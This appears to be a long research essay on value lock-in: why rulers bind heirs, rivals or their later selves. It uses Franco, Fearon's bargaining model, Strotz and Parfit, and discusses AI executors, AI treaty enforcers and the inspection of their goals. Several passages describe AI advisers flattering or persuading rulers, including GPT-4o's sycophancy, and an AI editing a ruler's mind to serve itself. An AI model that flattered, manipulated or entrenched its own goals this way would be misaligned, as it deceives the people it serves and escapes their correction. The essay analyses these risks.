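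Francisco Franco relied on law. A 1947 law made Spain a monarchy without a king and let Franco propose the future monarch or withdraw the proposal. A 1958 law declared the principles of his political movement permanent and unalterable. In 1969 he chose Prince Juan Carlos, who swore before the Cortes, the regime's parliament, to uphold those principles. Franco assured Spaniards that everything was "tied down, and well tied down". He also counted on a loyal admiral, Luis Carrero Blanco, to keep the regime on course, but Basque separatists killed Carrero Blanco in 1973.

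Franco died in November 1975. Juan Carlos's former law tutor, Torcuato Fernández-Miranda, became president of the Cortes and argued that even the unalterable principles could be changed, because the 1947 law contained a procedure for amending the regime's basic laws. A year after Franco's death, the Cortes voted 425 to 59 for a reform that led to its replacement by an elected parliament. Voters overwhelmingly approved the reform in a referendum, free elections followed in 1977, and in 1978 Spain adopted a democratic constitution that kept the monarchy Franco had restored.

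All three are famous failures, so they cannot show how often such attempts fail, but they are useful for showing what heirs tend to keep. Zhu Di, Deng and Juan Carlos each owed part of their authority to arrangements the dead ruler had made. Each had a reason to preserve whatever supported that authority, but much less reason to use it for the dead ruler's goals. An instruction that gives an heir legitimacy may last a long time, but he will also reinterpret it when it gets in his way.

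The three rulers wanted their successors to have less freedom than they had, but none of them bound himself. The Hongwu emperor kept revising his rules, Mao kept replacing his heirs, and Franco could have dropped Juan Carlos at any time before his death.

### Unamendable clauses and perpetual trusts

Constitutions offer a broader sample than these rulers. Many contain clauses that cannot be amended, such as the one in Iran's that establishes the official religion. The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai examined national constitutions from 1789 to 2013 and found such clauses in 17% of those adopted before 1945, 27% of those adopted from 1945 to 1988, and 54% of those adopted from 1989 onwards. People who write constitutions evidently want to restrict their successors, and have become more willing to try.

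But the typical unamendable clause covers less than a ruler's full set of goals. Many protect a republican form of government, and some protect basic rights or a federal system. The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution made human dignity and democratic government unamendable because they had just seen what a government without such limits could do. Unlike a ruler, the members of such an assembly often disagree and cannot know who will govern next, so each can accept a limit on his own side in return for the same limit on his opponents. The clause then also binds the people who wrote it, but this is little evidence of whether someone who expects to stay in charge would accept such a limit.

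Unamendable clauses like Iran's depend on later officials to uphold them. Honduras's 1982 constitution banned presidents from seeking re-election and made the ban unamendable. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court set the ban aside, and two years later President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term.

Private wealth provides a different test, because a rich person can often bind his descendants without binding himself. In a trust, the owner hands property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries on the owner's terms. English and American courts long limited how far into the future those terms could reach, usually to the lifetime of someone already alive plus 21 years. This limit was called the rule against perpetuities. From the 1980s on, many American states abolished the rule or allowed trusts to last for centuries. If the wish to control one's descendants were strong and widespread,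 one would expect the rich to move their money to those states.

When some US states abolished the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last, people moved money into trusts there, apparently to save tax. The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach studied the trust assets that banks reported to federal regulators, and estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to these states. States that abolished the rule but taxed the income of out-of-state trusts gained nothing noticeable. A federal reform in 1986 had taxed transfers that skip a generation but exempted a fixed amount for each donor, and a perpetual trust could keep the exempt money and its growth out of the estate tax for as long as the trust lasted. In a follow-up study, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found no sign that the states that already permitted perpetual trusts before 1986 had attracted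 extra business. So there seems to have been little demand for permanence when it brought no tax advantage.

This evidence has gaps. Figures on business moving between states can miss residents who set up perpetual trusts in their own state, and many donors give trustees wide discretion, so a trust can last for ever without enforcing any particular wish. The evidence also comes from wealthy families rather than rulers, and someone who has fought for a revolution may care far more about its future than a banker cares about how his great-grandchildren spend their inheritance. Still, the trusts count against the assumption that people will bind their descendants for ever as soon as the law lets them.

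### What AI executors would change

In a Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that past societies could change partly because those in power died, could not precisely determine the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that would reliably represent their goals after death. AI could weaken the last two limits even for a ruler who still dies. Such a ruler could leave AI systems to enforce his instructions and could also shape his heirs' preferences. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and that sufficiently advanced technology would probably let parents choose their biological children's preferences too.

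Executors of this kind would have changed some of the history above. Juan Carlos needed the Cortes, the army and the civil service to accept reform, and most of their members had careers to protect after Franco died. An AI executor would have no career and would gain nothing from a new regime. It could refuse to carry out the referendum and could control the soldiers anyone would need to overrule it.

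An AI executor would still have to interpret its instructions. Fernández-Miranda found a procedure that Franco had left open in his laws, and did not ask anyone to break them. An executor that followed only the text might have accepted his argument, but one that knew what Franco wanted would probably have rejected it. The Ming secretaries pose a harder problem because they acquired a chancellor's powers gradually. To stop them, an executor would have to decide how much work a secretary could do before he was in effect a chancellor. A more detailed account of the ruler's purposes would help it judge, but he would have to provide that account before he knew which disputes would arise.

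AI would also ease the succession dilemma. If AI systems run the army and obey only the ruler while he lives, a named heir has much less chance of seizing power early. The elite could rely on executors to keep delivering the rewards the ruler had promised. He could then choose his heir for loyalty to his aims and train him openly for decades. For some rulers this would be enough. If better selection raised the chance of keeping the ruler's aims at each handover from 0.7 to 0.99, the aims would survive ten handovers with a probability of about 0.90, and the heirs would remain free to respond to events. Over a hundred handovers, though, the probability would fall to about 0.37. A ruler who cares about the very distant future therefore has a reason to bind his heirs even if he trusts the first few completely.

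Fear of successors is mainly a reason for a ruler to bind others. It also gives him a reason to stay in office as long as possible, since this postpones the next handover. A ruler who expected never to die would have little need to bind his heirs. The fear gives him no direct reason to bind himself, because the executors can keep accepting his amendments for as long as he lives.

Someone else might still exploit that exception. According to the historian Sima Qian, when China's First Emperor died on a journey in 210 BC, his chief eunuch and his chancellor concealed the death and forged an order in his name telling his eldest son to kill himself. The son obeyed, and they put a younger brother on the throne. AI executors that accept any order from the ruler could be deceived in the same way by anyone able to imitate him, steal his credentials or hide his death. A ruler who feared this might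 require a long delay before any amendment took effect, or give up the power to amend a few provisions he was sure about. Both measures would limit his own power, so he would prefer a reliable way of proving his identity if he could get one.

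## Rivals, supporters and the need to make promises believable

If a ruler is free to break any promise, others may refuse to make deals with him. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side could profit later by breaking it and cannot prove that it will not. A commitment problem can give a ruler a direct reason to limit his own power, which fear of successors does not.

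### A deal that the stronger side would break

Suppose two powers, North and South, divide an income of 100 each decade for two decades. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take all the income from then on. North has a 20% chance of winning a war now, but it is building better military AI, which will raise its chance to 85% in the second decade.

If South attacks now, it can expect 80% of 200, minus the cost of 10, which is 150. Both sides would do better if South peacefully took 80 in each decade and North took 20. But by the second decade South could expect only 5 from a war, so North could demand 95 and South would give in. Even if North gave South all the income in the first decade, South would get only 105 in total.

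| Outcome | North's total | South's total |
|---|---|---|
| South attacks now | 30 | 150 |
| Both keep to a division of 20 and 80 | 40 | 160 |
| North gives up everything now and takes what it can later | 95 | 105 |

South therefore attacks, and North loses 10 compared with a deal it would gladly have signed.

The example simplifies a model by the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his version the two sides divide the income indefinitely. Let *p*₁ be the rising side's present chance of winning, *p*₂ its chance from the next period on, *c* the declining side's cost of war as a share of one period's income, and δ the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one. The declining side attacks if

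δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

With North's chances of winning, a δ of 0.9 and a war that costs South a whole period's income, the left side is 0.565 and the right side is 0.01.

In this model both sides know exactly what the other wants, and neither ever changes its aims. South fears the peace terms it will have to accept once North is stronger, though it does not expect North to attack. Fearon finds the same fear among German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made war more likely in combination with other causes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his argument to AI and concludes that the risk of war is significant before one state develops superintelligence.

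The rising side can sometimes avoid a war by limiting its own strength. If North restricted its military AI so that its chance of winning rose only to 40%, South could get 150 from peace and would have no reason to attack. North would get 50, which is better than the 30 it could expect from war, and it would not have to lock in any of its goals.

### Supporters who expect the ruler to cheat them

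A ruler can have the same problem with his own supporters. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson models an island whose ruler must sometimes defeat challengers. The ruler needs captains to fight for him, and they will fight only if they expect him to pay them after he wins, but once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

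A ruler with *n* captains defeats a challenger with *m* captains with probability *n*ˢ/(*n*ˢ + *m*ˢ), where *s* measures how much a larger force helps. Suppose *s* is 1.5, the island yields 100 a year, a battle costs each captain 1, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. Each captain then needs to expect at least 0.5 a year to be willing to fight an equally large force.

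The number of captains the ruler can keep depends on how the others react when he cheats one. If he deals with each captain separately, only the cheated one deserts. Under these assumptions he can credibly keep about 66, because with any more he would gain by quietly dropping a few. If the captains meet at court and will all desert him when he cheats any one of them, he can credibly keep 80. Myerson proves that a ruler without a court would always benefit from being able to commit to a larger force than he can credibly maintain. A court gives his supporters the power to bring him down, but it also lets him keep a larger force, which makes him harder for rivals to defeat.

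Other institutions may be less effective. In *Accessing the State*, Anne Meng argues that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens people who could challenge him. A council that meets regularly but controls no troops or money would do little to reassure a captain.

AI could provide a different guarantee, such as an AI-run treasury that keeps paying a ruler's supporters even if he orders it to stop. But AI soldiers could also make his captains unnecessary. The engineers and officers who help him build an automated army may foresee this, and they have the most bargaining power before they finish. If they ask for a guarantee then, the ruler may have to accept limits he would never accept afterwards.

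Most such guarantees would cover money, jobs and personal safety, which would leave the ruler free to change his other policies. Ideological supporters may want more. Clergy who help a ruler take power because he promised to make their religion official will worry that he might lose his faith, and they could ask for a law he cannot repeal. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines an extremist who goes further and makes his preference for his party irrevocable to prove his loyalty. If rulers could alter their own minds like this, supporters might start favoring candidates who were willing to do it.

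### AI systems as guarantors of treaties

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could solve commitment problems between groups that disagree about values. The groups would agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems to uphold it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. In the example, North could build AI forces that refused any order to take more than 20 in the second decade. South would then have no reason to attack. North would gain 10 by giving up a power it would otherwise have used, so its ruler would have a motive to bind himself.

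MacAskill's Forethought essay describes a version in which two countries sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to comply with it. Each country would need to verify that the other had done so. He thinks verification would be possible in principle if researchers learned to work out an AI system's goals by examining its internal workings. Both countries might want such a treaty to avoid the waste of war or economic conflict.

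Inspectors would first have to find every relevant system, since a secret drone force could make the treaty worthless. They would also have to establish what each system would do if its own government ordered it to break the treaty. To show how much testing could reveal, Finnveden and colleagues imagine inspectors with unlimited digital copies of a person. The inspectors could hold thousands of conversations with the copies, stress some, drug others, let some live for years in different surroundings, and monitor their brains for signs of lying. Inspectors could test AI systems in similar ways. They would then have to confirm that the systems in service were the ones they had tested, and check again after each update. They would also need to watch chip factories and data centres, because a country that could quickly build a second army would have given up very little.

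Governments may refuse inspections like these because they could reveal military secrets. Fearon describes how Japan's leaders knew before their 1904 war with Russia that their forces were stronger than the Russians believed. They could not convince the Russians without revealing how they planned to fight, which would have reduced their chance of winning. Similarly, a rival that examined a military AI closely enough to learn its goals might also discover its tactics and weaknesses. The two sides could instead use an inspection program that reported only whether a system complied, but both would have to trust it.

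Current agreements on military AI are far looser. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC after returning from talks in Shenzhen that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September, both governments had issued written statements about an earlier agreement on a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

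Even with a signed text, neither country could check whether the other was keeping the Shenzhen promise. From abroad, an officer who takes two seconds to approve every target an AI system proposes may look the same as one who considers each target carefully. The promise also limits what treaty enforcers could do. It would allow AI forces to refuse an illegal order to attack, but not to launch a major attack on a treaty-breaker without human involvement.

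### Promises about conduct

The promise Bessent described covers only how the two countries use AI in war. Both leaders could keep it while changing their minds about everything else, or while wanting each other's territory. Most deals between rivals likewise cover actions rather than goals, because each side mainly needs to know what the other will do.

Making a ruler's goals permanent often would not make his promises more believable. In the example, North's goals never change, and South attacks anyway. South would be no safer if North made its desire for income permanent. Permanent goals help only if they favour keeping the promise. A ruler irrevocably committed to spreading his religion by conquest would be a worse treaty partner than one who might lose interest.

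Limits on conduct can also be temporary. AI forces could refuse to cross a border for thirty years, or until both governments agreed to lift the restriction. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay that such treaties need not last indefinitely.

Some promises are hard to reduce to a list of forbidden acts. Suppose a ruler promises a neighbouring state that he will protect a religious minority. He could close their schools, citing safety, move their jobs elsewhere and tax the food they eat, all without breaking a rule. The neighbour might therefore insist on enforcers that understand the purpose of the treaty and care about the minority's welfare. The enforcers would need a stable goal, but the ruler could go on disliking the minority as long as he could not overrule the enforcers.

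### Changing goals to win trust

Bargaining can give an agent a reason to abandon some of its goals. Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation include making a threat believable, and later writers on AI have used game theory to extend the idea to promises. In one example, an AI system promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. She does not believe the promise, because once she has treated the system well, it would be better off withholding the reward. If the system visibly changes its goals so that it strongly dislikes breaking its word, she will believe it, and the system may do better even by its original goals. This works only if the system cares how others treat it and they can observe at least some of its goals.

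Two rulers cannot rewrite their own minds in this way today, but they could put their armies under AI systems that pursued a mixture of their goals. Suppose one wants temples to the sun and the other wants temples to the moon. Without an alliance, each would build 100. If they trusted each other and pooled their resources, they could build 150 of each kind. Giving control to AI systems that valued the two kinds equally would leave both rulers better off by their original standards.

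Later bargains could destroy what the first one protected. Suppose a third power that loves moon temples and hates sun temples threatens to attack unless the AI systems adopt its goals. War would leave 50 temples of each kind, while agreement would produce 400 moon temples and no sun temples. The AI systems value both kinds equally, so they prefer 400 temples to 100 and agree. Each change makes sense under the goals in force at the time, yet the first ruler ends up with nothing he originally wanted.

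He could have guarded against this by insisting, in the first bargain, that the systems never accept a later change that served his original goal less well. But his ally would then have less reason to trust the arrangement, since the systems would still judge every change by that goal. The ally would also worry that he had hidden a way to restore it later. Bargaining can therefore make goals permanent, but those goals may be a compromise that neither ruler held at the start.

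### Competition and fixed goals

Rivals can also defeat a ruler whose goals weaken him. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated but rearmed after a US fleet arrived in 1853. Historians disagree about how far the suppression went. If an unalterable law had banned guns, Japan's rulers could not have rearmed.

Small disadvantages add up if they last. Suppose two states start with equal economies, and one has a permanent religious law that reduces its growth from 5% a year to 4%. After a century the other state's economy is 2.6 times as large, and after three centuries it is nearly 18 times as large. A ruler who can repeal the law may do so when he sees his rival pulling ahead. A ruler who has bound himself to keep it has to hope that his rival is peaceful or that defence is much easier than attack.

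The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that MacAskill, in his book *What We Owe the Future*, mixes up two processes that could stop values from changing. One power with stable values might take over the world and prevent any change to them, or competition among many powers might make certain values most common because they help their holders succeed. Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable in either case, since firms, cities and nations can last a very long time while their values change greatly.

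Critics like Hanson have objected that technology could remove many causes of political change, such as ageing and natural disasters, without stopping states from attacking one another. Defenders of the lock-in argument reply that the long-term outcome might still be predictable. If military competition never ended, the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings might eventually populate most of the galaxy. In one version, the population keeps growing until almost everyone has to work constantly to survive. Such an outcome would count as lock-in under the broad definition, because it would leave few likely futures. But no ruler would have chosen it, and a ruler's present goals would survive only if they helped the ruler's side compete or at least did not hinder it.

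AI could weaken this pressure. Soldiers and workers may perform badly for a cause they dislike. Finnveden and colleagues expect that, once researchers can align AI systems reliably, a ruler's values will limit what he can get from AI much less than what he can get from people. A state devoted to building temples could then use the same weapons and research methods as a state devoted to conquest. It would still lose the resources it spent on temples, and it would be at a disadvantage if its goals forbade a useful technology. Competition therefore threatens some fixed goals more than others. A ruler who wants his religion to prevail in the end, and does not care how, could postpone the temples until he had won.

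### Power without rivals

Lock-in is easiest for a ruler whom no rival at home or abroad could remove or seriously harm. Such a ruler does not have to compete with states whose goals make them more competitive. If AI systems do all the work that keeps him in power, he also does not need human supporters. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could produce enough loyal AI systems to supervise everyone who might threaten it.

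But rivals and supporters now give the same ruler little reason to bind himself. He has no equal to make a treaty with, and he can withhold his captains' pay without weakening his army. Myerson's argument explains why a contender for power accepts a court and why a secure ruler would want to abolish it.

The timing of reliable verification matters because a ruler has the strongest reason to make binding promises while other people can still stop him, and may be best able to ignore them a few years later. If verification arrives before anyone becomes dominant, rivals and supporters could demand enforcers that keep restraining the winner after he no longer needs their help. He might then remain bound for centuries by a promise he made under a few months of intense pressure. If verification arrives after someone has become dominant, he will have little reason to use it on himself.

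A dominant ruler might still fear rivals who do not exist yet. Someone could invent a new weapon, officers could conspire against him, or settlers could leave for another star and return with an army. These threats give him good reason to monitor weapons research and space travel, and perhaps to threaten automatic retaliation, but he could do all of that without locking in his religion or any other final goal. He knows little about what future rivals will be able to do, so he may want to keep his policies flexible. If he needs to reassure one of them, he can make a binding promise then.

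Alien civilisations may be the hardest rivals to prevent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson expects a civilisation from Earth to face competition from them in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues also think first contact is probably billions of years away. The aliens' economic and military power might match or exceed that of a ruler who had dominated Earth until then. He could prepare by accumulating resources and improving his defences, but he could not know in advance which of his goals the aliens would find reassuring.

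## Fear of one's own later self

A ruler may worry that he will one day undo his own work, even if he has no heirs to restrain or rivals to reassure. For example, a revolutionary may grow fond of luxury or a believer may lose his faith. This is the only motive whose direct aim is to bind the ruler himself, because a law he could still amend would not protect his work from his later self.

### Preferences that reverse

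Economists study a version of the problem in which a person's goals do not change. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered someone who plans how to spend a fixed stock of wealth over time and can revise the plan whenever he likes. Strotz showed that this person will generally depart from the plan even if everything turns out as expected. The cause is how the person discounts the future, meaning how much less he cares about a benefit the further away it is.

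Suppose a ruler has a fund that he can spend in ten years on a palace, which he values at 60, or in twelve years on a university, which he values at 100. He divides the value of anything by one plus the number of years he has to wait for it. Today the palace is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the university is worth 100/13, or about 7.7, so he plans to build the university. Ten years later the palace is worth 60, but the university is two years away and worth 100/3, or about 33, so he builds the palace. His preference reversed after eight years, when each was worth 20.

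This is called time inconsistency, when a plan that seems best now will predictably not seem best when the time comes to carry it out. Strotz proved that people can be sure of avoiding it only if they discount at a constant rate. If the ruler discounted value by 10% for each year of delay, the university would always be worth 35% more to him than the palace.

Strotz calls a person who does not foresee the reversal a "spendthrift". Someone who does foresee it can precommit by removing the tempting option or penalizing it. If he cannot precommit, he can choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. Suppose the ruler could also spend the fund today on roads, which he values at 6.5.

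| The ruler | What he does | Value to him today |
|---|---|---|
| Does not foresee the reversal | Waits for the university, then builds the palace | 5.5 |
| Foresees it but cannot bind himself | Builds the roads now | 6.5 |
| Foresees it and can bind himself | Locks the fund until the university is due | 7.7 |

The third ruler would give something up to get the lock. Strotz chose to receive his academic salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. He was more puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He thought they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they will also give something up to keep their options open.

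The ruler in this example needs to fix only a date. How much he values each building never changes, and the lock can end once the university is built. Time inconsistency could therefore lead a ruler to tie up a fund or schedule an election, but it gives him little reason to make a religion official forever. It might give him a reason if the temptation kept returning, for example if he could raise money at any time by seizing the temples' land.

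### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, and stops their ears with wax. When the ship is out of earshot, they untie him.

The political theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses as his model of self-binding in the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his account, people bind themselves when they act now to make themselves more likely to carry out a certain decision later. They must use something outside their own minds, such as a rope, so a firm resolution does not count. Ulysses is not fully rational, since a fully rational man would not need the ropes, but he knows his weakness and plans around it.

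In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of his 2000 book, Elster returns to the subject and lists what people may want to protect themselves against: passion, changes of preference and two kinds of time inconsistency. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. Some of these methods would restrict a ruler very little. If he feared his own temper, he could have AI systems wait a week before carrying out any execution order, while leaving his other choices unrestricted.

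Many writers have compared a society adopting a constitution to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Spinoza, in a passage quoted in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), applies the comparison to kings. He argues that the fundamental laws are the king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an order to break them are obeying the king completely. An AI enforcer that rejected a ruler's attempt to repeal his own constitution would be obedient in the same sense.

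Elster had come to doubt that constitutions usually work like this. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the criticism that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but more accurate than the idea that people write constitutions mainly to bind themselves. He notes that even Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears. Without it, they might have steered for the Sirens themselves. A ruler who wanted to bind himself would likewise need control over his officials, who might otherwise help him escape.

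The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust (Pelc 2026, in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*). Their case is unusually easy because Ulysses has told them beforehand what the song will do to him, and its effect ends when they row away. If a ruler lost his faith gradually over twenty years, his enforcers could not identify a moment when a spell had begun or ended.

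### Which self has authority

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case closer to a ruler's. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self", and in middle age he does ask her to consent.

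In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thinks the wife could plausibly feel still bound by her promise. Her situation differs from that of Ulysses' crew because her husband, unlike Ulysses, may be thinking clearly. People normally believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can consistently consider herself still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so cannot release her.

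Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning also undermines the young man's gift. Parfit accepts that a promise binds only the person who makes it. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one was giving away somebody else's land. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, which weakens her own promise. Beck suggests that, if her husband's change of ideals counts as a death, she is now his widow, and the document does not mention a widow's consent.

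The objection is strong in the case of rulers. If a ruler says he will be a different person after losing his faith, he explains why his enforcers might ignore that person, but binding himself then looks like binding a successor. If he says he will be the same person, it is hard to see why his earlier order should outrank his later one. Strotz faced the same difficulty in economics, where he described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He was still inclined to trust people's plans for their own saving and spending if the plans started a couple of years ahead. That is a good reason to side with the earlier self against impatience, but a much weaker one when the later self has had twenty more years to think.

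None of this prevents the earlier self from acting, since he acts first. The young Russian had two advantages that most rulers lack. He was giving up land he had never owned, whereas a ruler in office would be giving up power he was used to. And once the peasants had the land, nobody would need to keep enforcing the gift against him, but a permanent official religion needs enforcement for as long as it lasts.

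### Solon and Darius

After Solon gave Athens new laws in the early sixth century BC, he went abroad for ten years. He said he wanted to see the world, but according to Herodotus he left so that nobody could make him repeal any of the laws. The Athenians had sworn to keep them for ten years and could not change them without him. Plutarch adds that people had been visiting Solon every day to praise the laws, criticise them or suggest additions.

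Solon seems to have feared other people's pressure more than any change in his own convictions. Leaving Athens worked because he was willing to give up his influence there, which a ruler who wants to stay in office cannot do. His absence was also temporary, and he was free to come back with different views.

The biblical Book of Daniel tells of a king who bound himself without meaning to. Officials jealous of Daniel, a Jewish administrator, persuade King Darius to sign a decree that for thirty days anyone who prays to any god or man except the king will be thrown into a den of lions. Under the law of the Medes and Persians, not even the king can alter a signed decree. Daniel keeps praying, and the officials report him. Darius spends the rest of the day looking for a way to save him, fails, and has him thrown to the lions. Daniel survives the night, and Darius has the accusers thrown in instead.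 The story is probably legend, since historians cannot match this Darius to any known king.

Spinoza cites the story of Darius in the Book of Daniel as a precedent for laws that kings cannot repeal, but the story also shows how such laws can go wrong. Officials exploited both Darius's vanity and the rule against changing his decrees. The decree was due to expire in a month, but he regretted it in less than a day. A ruler who fears that flatterers will corrupt him in old age may want an unalterable law, but if flatterers have already influenced him, the law will preserve what they wanted.

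### What a ruler might fear in himself

Age may affect a ruler's judgement before he notices it. Tunisia's president for life, Habib Bourguiba, was 84 in November 1987, when his prime minister had doctors declare him unfit to govern and took his place. A ruler could arrange for regular tests of his competence, which would leave him free to change his policies while he was well, but whoever ran the tests would have a way to remove him. If he trusted nobody to run them, he might prefer to lock in his most important policies while he still could.

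A ruler might also fear becoming more merciful. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered Kalinga in about 261 BC. In later inscriptions, he expressed remorse for the 100,000 people killed there and urged his descendants not to seek new conquests. If the younger Ashoka had foreseen this change, he would have had a reason to commit himself to conquest, and the older Ashoka would have been horrified to be bound by that commitment. Other rulers have grown crueller, and a ruler who expected to do so might want to bind himself to protect his subjects.

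AI systems could make flattery and persuasion harder to resist. An AI adviser could talk to a ruler every day for years and learn which arguments move him, while a courtier has to guess what will please him. AI can also flatter without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too eager to please its users. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill mentions highly persuasive new ideologies among the upheavals that rapid AI progress might bring. He also points out that a dictator would face no pressure to justify his moral views and need never encounter opposing ones.

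A ruler who worried that AI systems would talk him out of his goals could forbid his enforcers to accept any change he made after talking only to AI systems, or require himself to defend the change before human critics. A complete ban on changes would be simpler and harder to evade. But he would probably rely on AI advisers to draft the ban, and an adviser persuasive enough to change his goals later could also persuade him to lock in the wrong ones.

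### Changing the mind instead of the law

Laws and ropes restrain the later self but leave it wanting to escape. Strotz remarks that people should expect to regret a precommitment at some point, since otherwise it would have had no purpose. MacAskill describes a technology that would remove the regret as well. People can now change their own beliefs and preferences only clumsily, through their choice of friends, reading or drugs, but he argues that in future they will probably be able to choose them precisely. This would be easiest for digital people, because engineers could edit the code or neural weights that make up their minds. A good enough understanding of the brain might eventually make it possible for biological people too.

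The zealot who makes himself certain of his religion is the most direct case. MacAskill also considers preferences that include a desire to keep them, such as wanting to obey a certain religious teacher and wanting to keep that desire. The person could still reverse the change, but he would never want to. People who aren't zealots might make such changes too, for example if their community pressed them to give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of views it considered racist or communist. Even someone who made no change permanent could end up with very different preferences depending on which change he made first, because each change would affect what he chose to change next.

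A ruler who modified himself to keep his present goal would give up less than one who bound himself with an unrepealable law. His AI systems could go on obeying him, so he could keep all his power, and he could adapt his policies to new events as long as they served the goal. He would also never have to live under a law he hated. Because this removes two of the main deterrents to binding oneself, MacAskill worries about people who modify themselves and then hold power for an extremely long time.

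Other risks would still deter the ruler from having his mind edited. An engineer or AI system that could make him permanently loyal to his religion could instead make him loyal to that engineer or system. He could not easily check the result, because he would be using the edited mind to do so. Changing his own convictions would also not bind his heirs, so if he was mortal, he would still need enforcers.

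### How well people foresee their own changes

A ruler will take precautions against his later self only if he expects to change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people seem to expect too little change. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them visitors to the website of a French television programme. They compared, for example, how much 40-year-olds expected to change over the next ten years with how much 50-year-olds said they had changed over the past ten.

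Quoidbach and colleagues found that, at every age they could study, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the last ten. This was true of personality, preferences such as favourite foods and hobbies, and the importance people gave to ten basic values, including success and security. The gap for values was smaller among older people but still present among those over 50, a group that includes many rulers. The researchers suggest that people think well of their present values and are reluctant to imagine losing them, and that they may also mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for evidence that it is unlikely.

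Jarrett (2013) pointed out an obvious weakness in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*: Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow anyone to see whether the predictions came true. People might have exaggerated how much they had changed in the past, rather than underestimated how much they would change in the future. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked this for personality against an American survey that tested 3,808 adults twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 would mean no change, the similarity between the Americans' two sets of scores was 0.52. The French participants' memories implied 0.51 and their predictions 0.65, so the predictions looked like the source of the error. But the two surveys used different questionnaires, and the researchers did no such check for values.

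Jarrett also noted that "no change" may be the best guess for someone who expects to change but does not know in which direction. A moderately devout person who is equally likely to become more or less devout should predict staying the same, even if staying exactly the same is unlikely. To avoid this problem, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", though not about their values in particular, and again found that the change people expected was smaller than the change people remembered.

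Later research supports part of the finding. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* compared laypeople's beliefs with data collected from the same people over time, and found that laypeople underestimated the cumulative change in all five main personality traits. They made this mistake much less often about other things, including self and identity. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) examined 2,390 Americans who had predicted their life satisfaction about a decade ahead. On a scale from 0 to 10, they predicted an average change of 0.82 points, up or down, and experienced 0.97. Quoidbach and colleagues regard a gap of this kind as confirmation. Busseri and Harris reply that only 36% of the participants expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much.

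The tendency may also depend on culture. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants remembered an average change in their values of 1.61 over the past ten years and expected only 1.09 over the next ten. For Chinese participants the figures were 1.18 and 1.10, too close to count as a difference. Many rulers would plausibly underestimate how much their values will change, but the evidence is better for personality than for values, and none of it comes from rulers.

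A ruler with this illusion could be either less or more willing to bind himself. Suppose there is a 30% chance that he will turn against his official religion, but he thinks it is 5%. If he would lose 10 by setting up a lock and gain 60 from it should he otherwise abandon the religion, the lock is worth having, because its expected gain is 30% of 60, or 18. He thinks the expected gain is only 3, so he does not set it up. Now suppose the clergy offer him support worth 10 if he makes the law unrepealable, and he would lose 60 if he later changed his mind and could not repeal it. He should refuse, because the expected loss is 18, but he thinks it is 3 and accepts.

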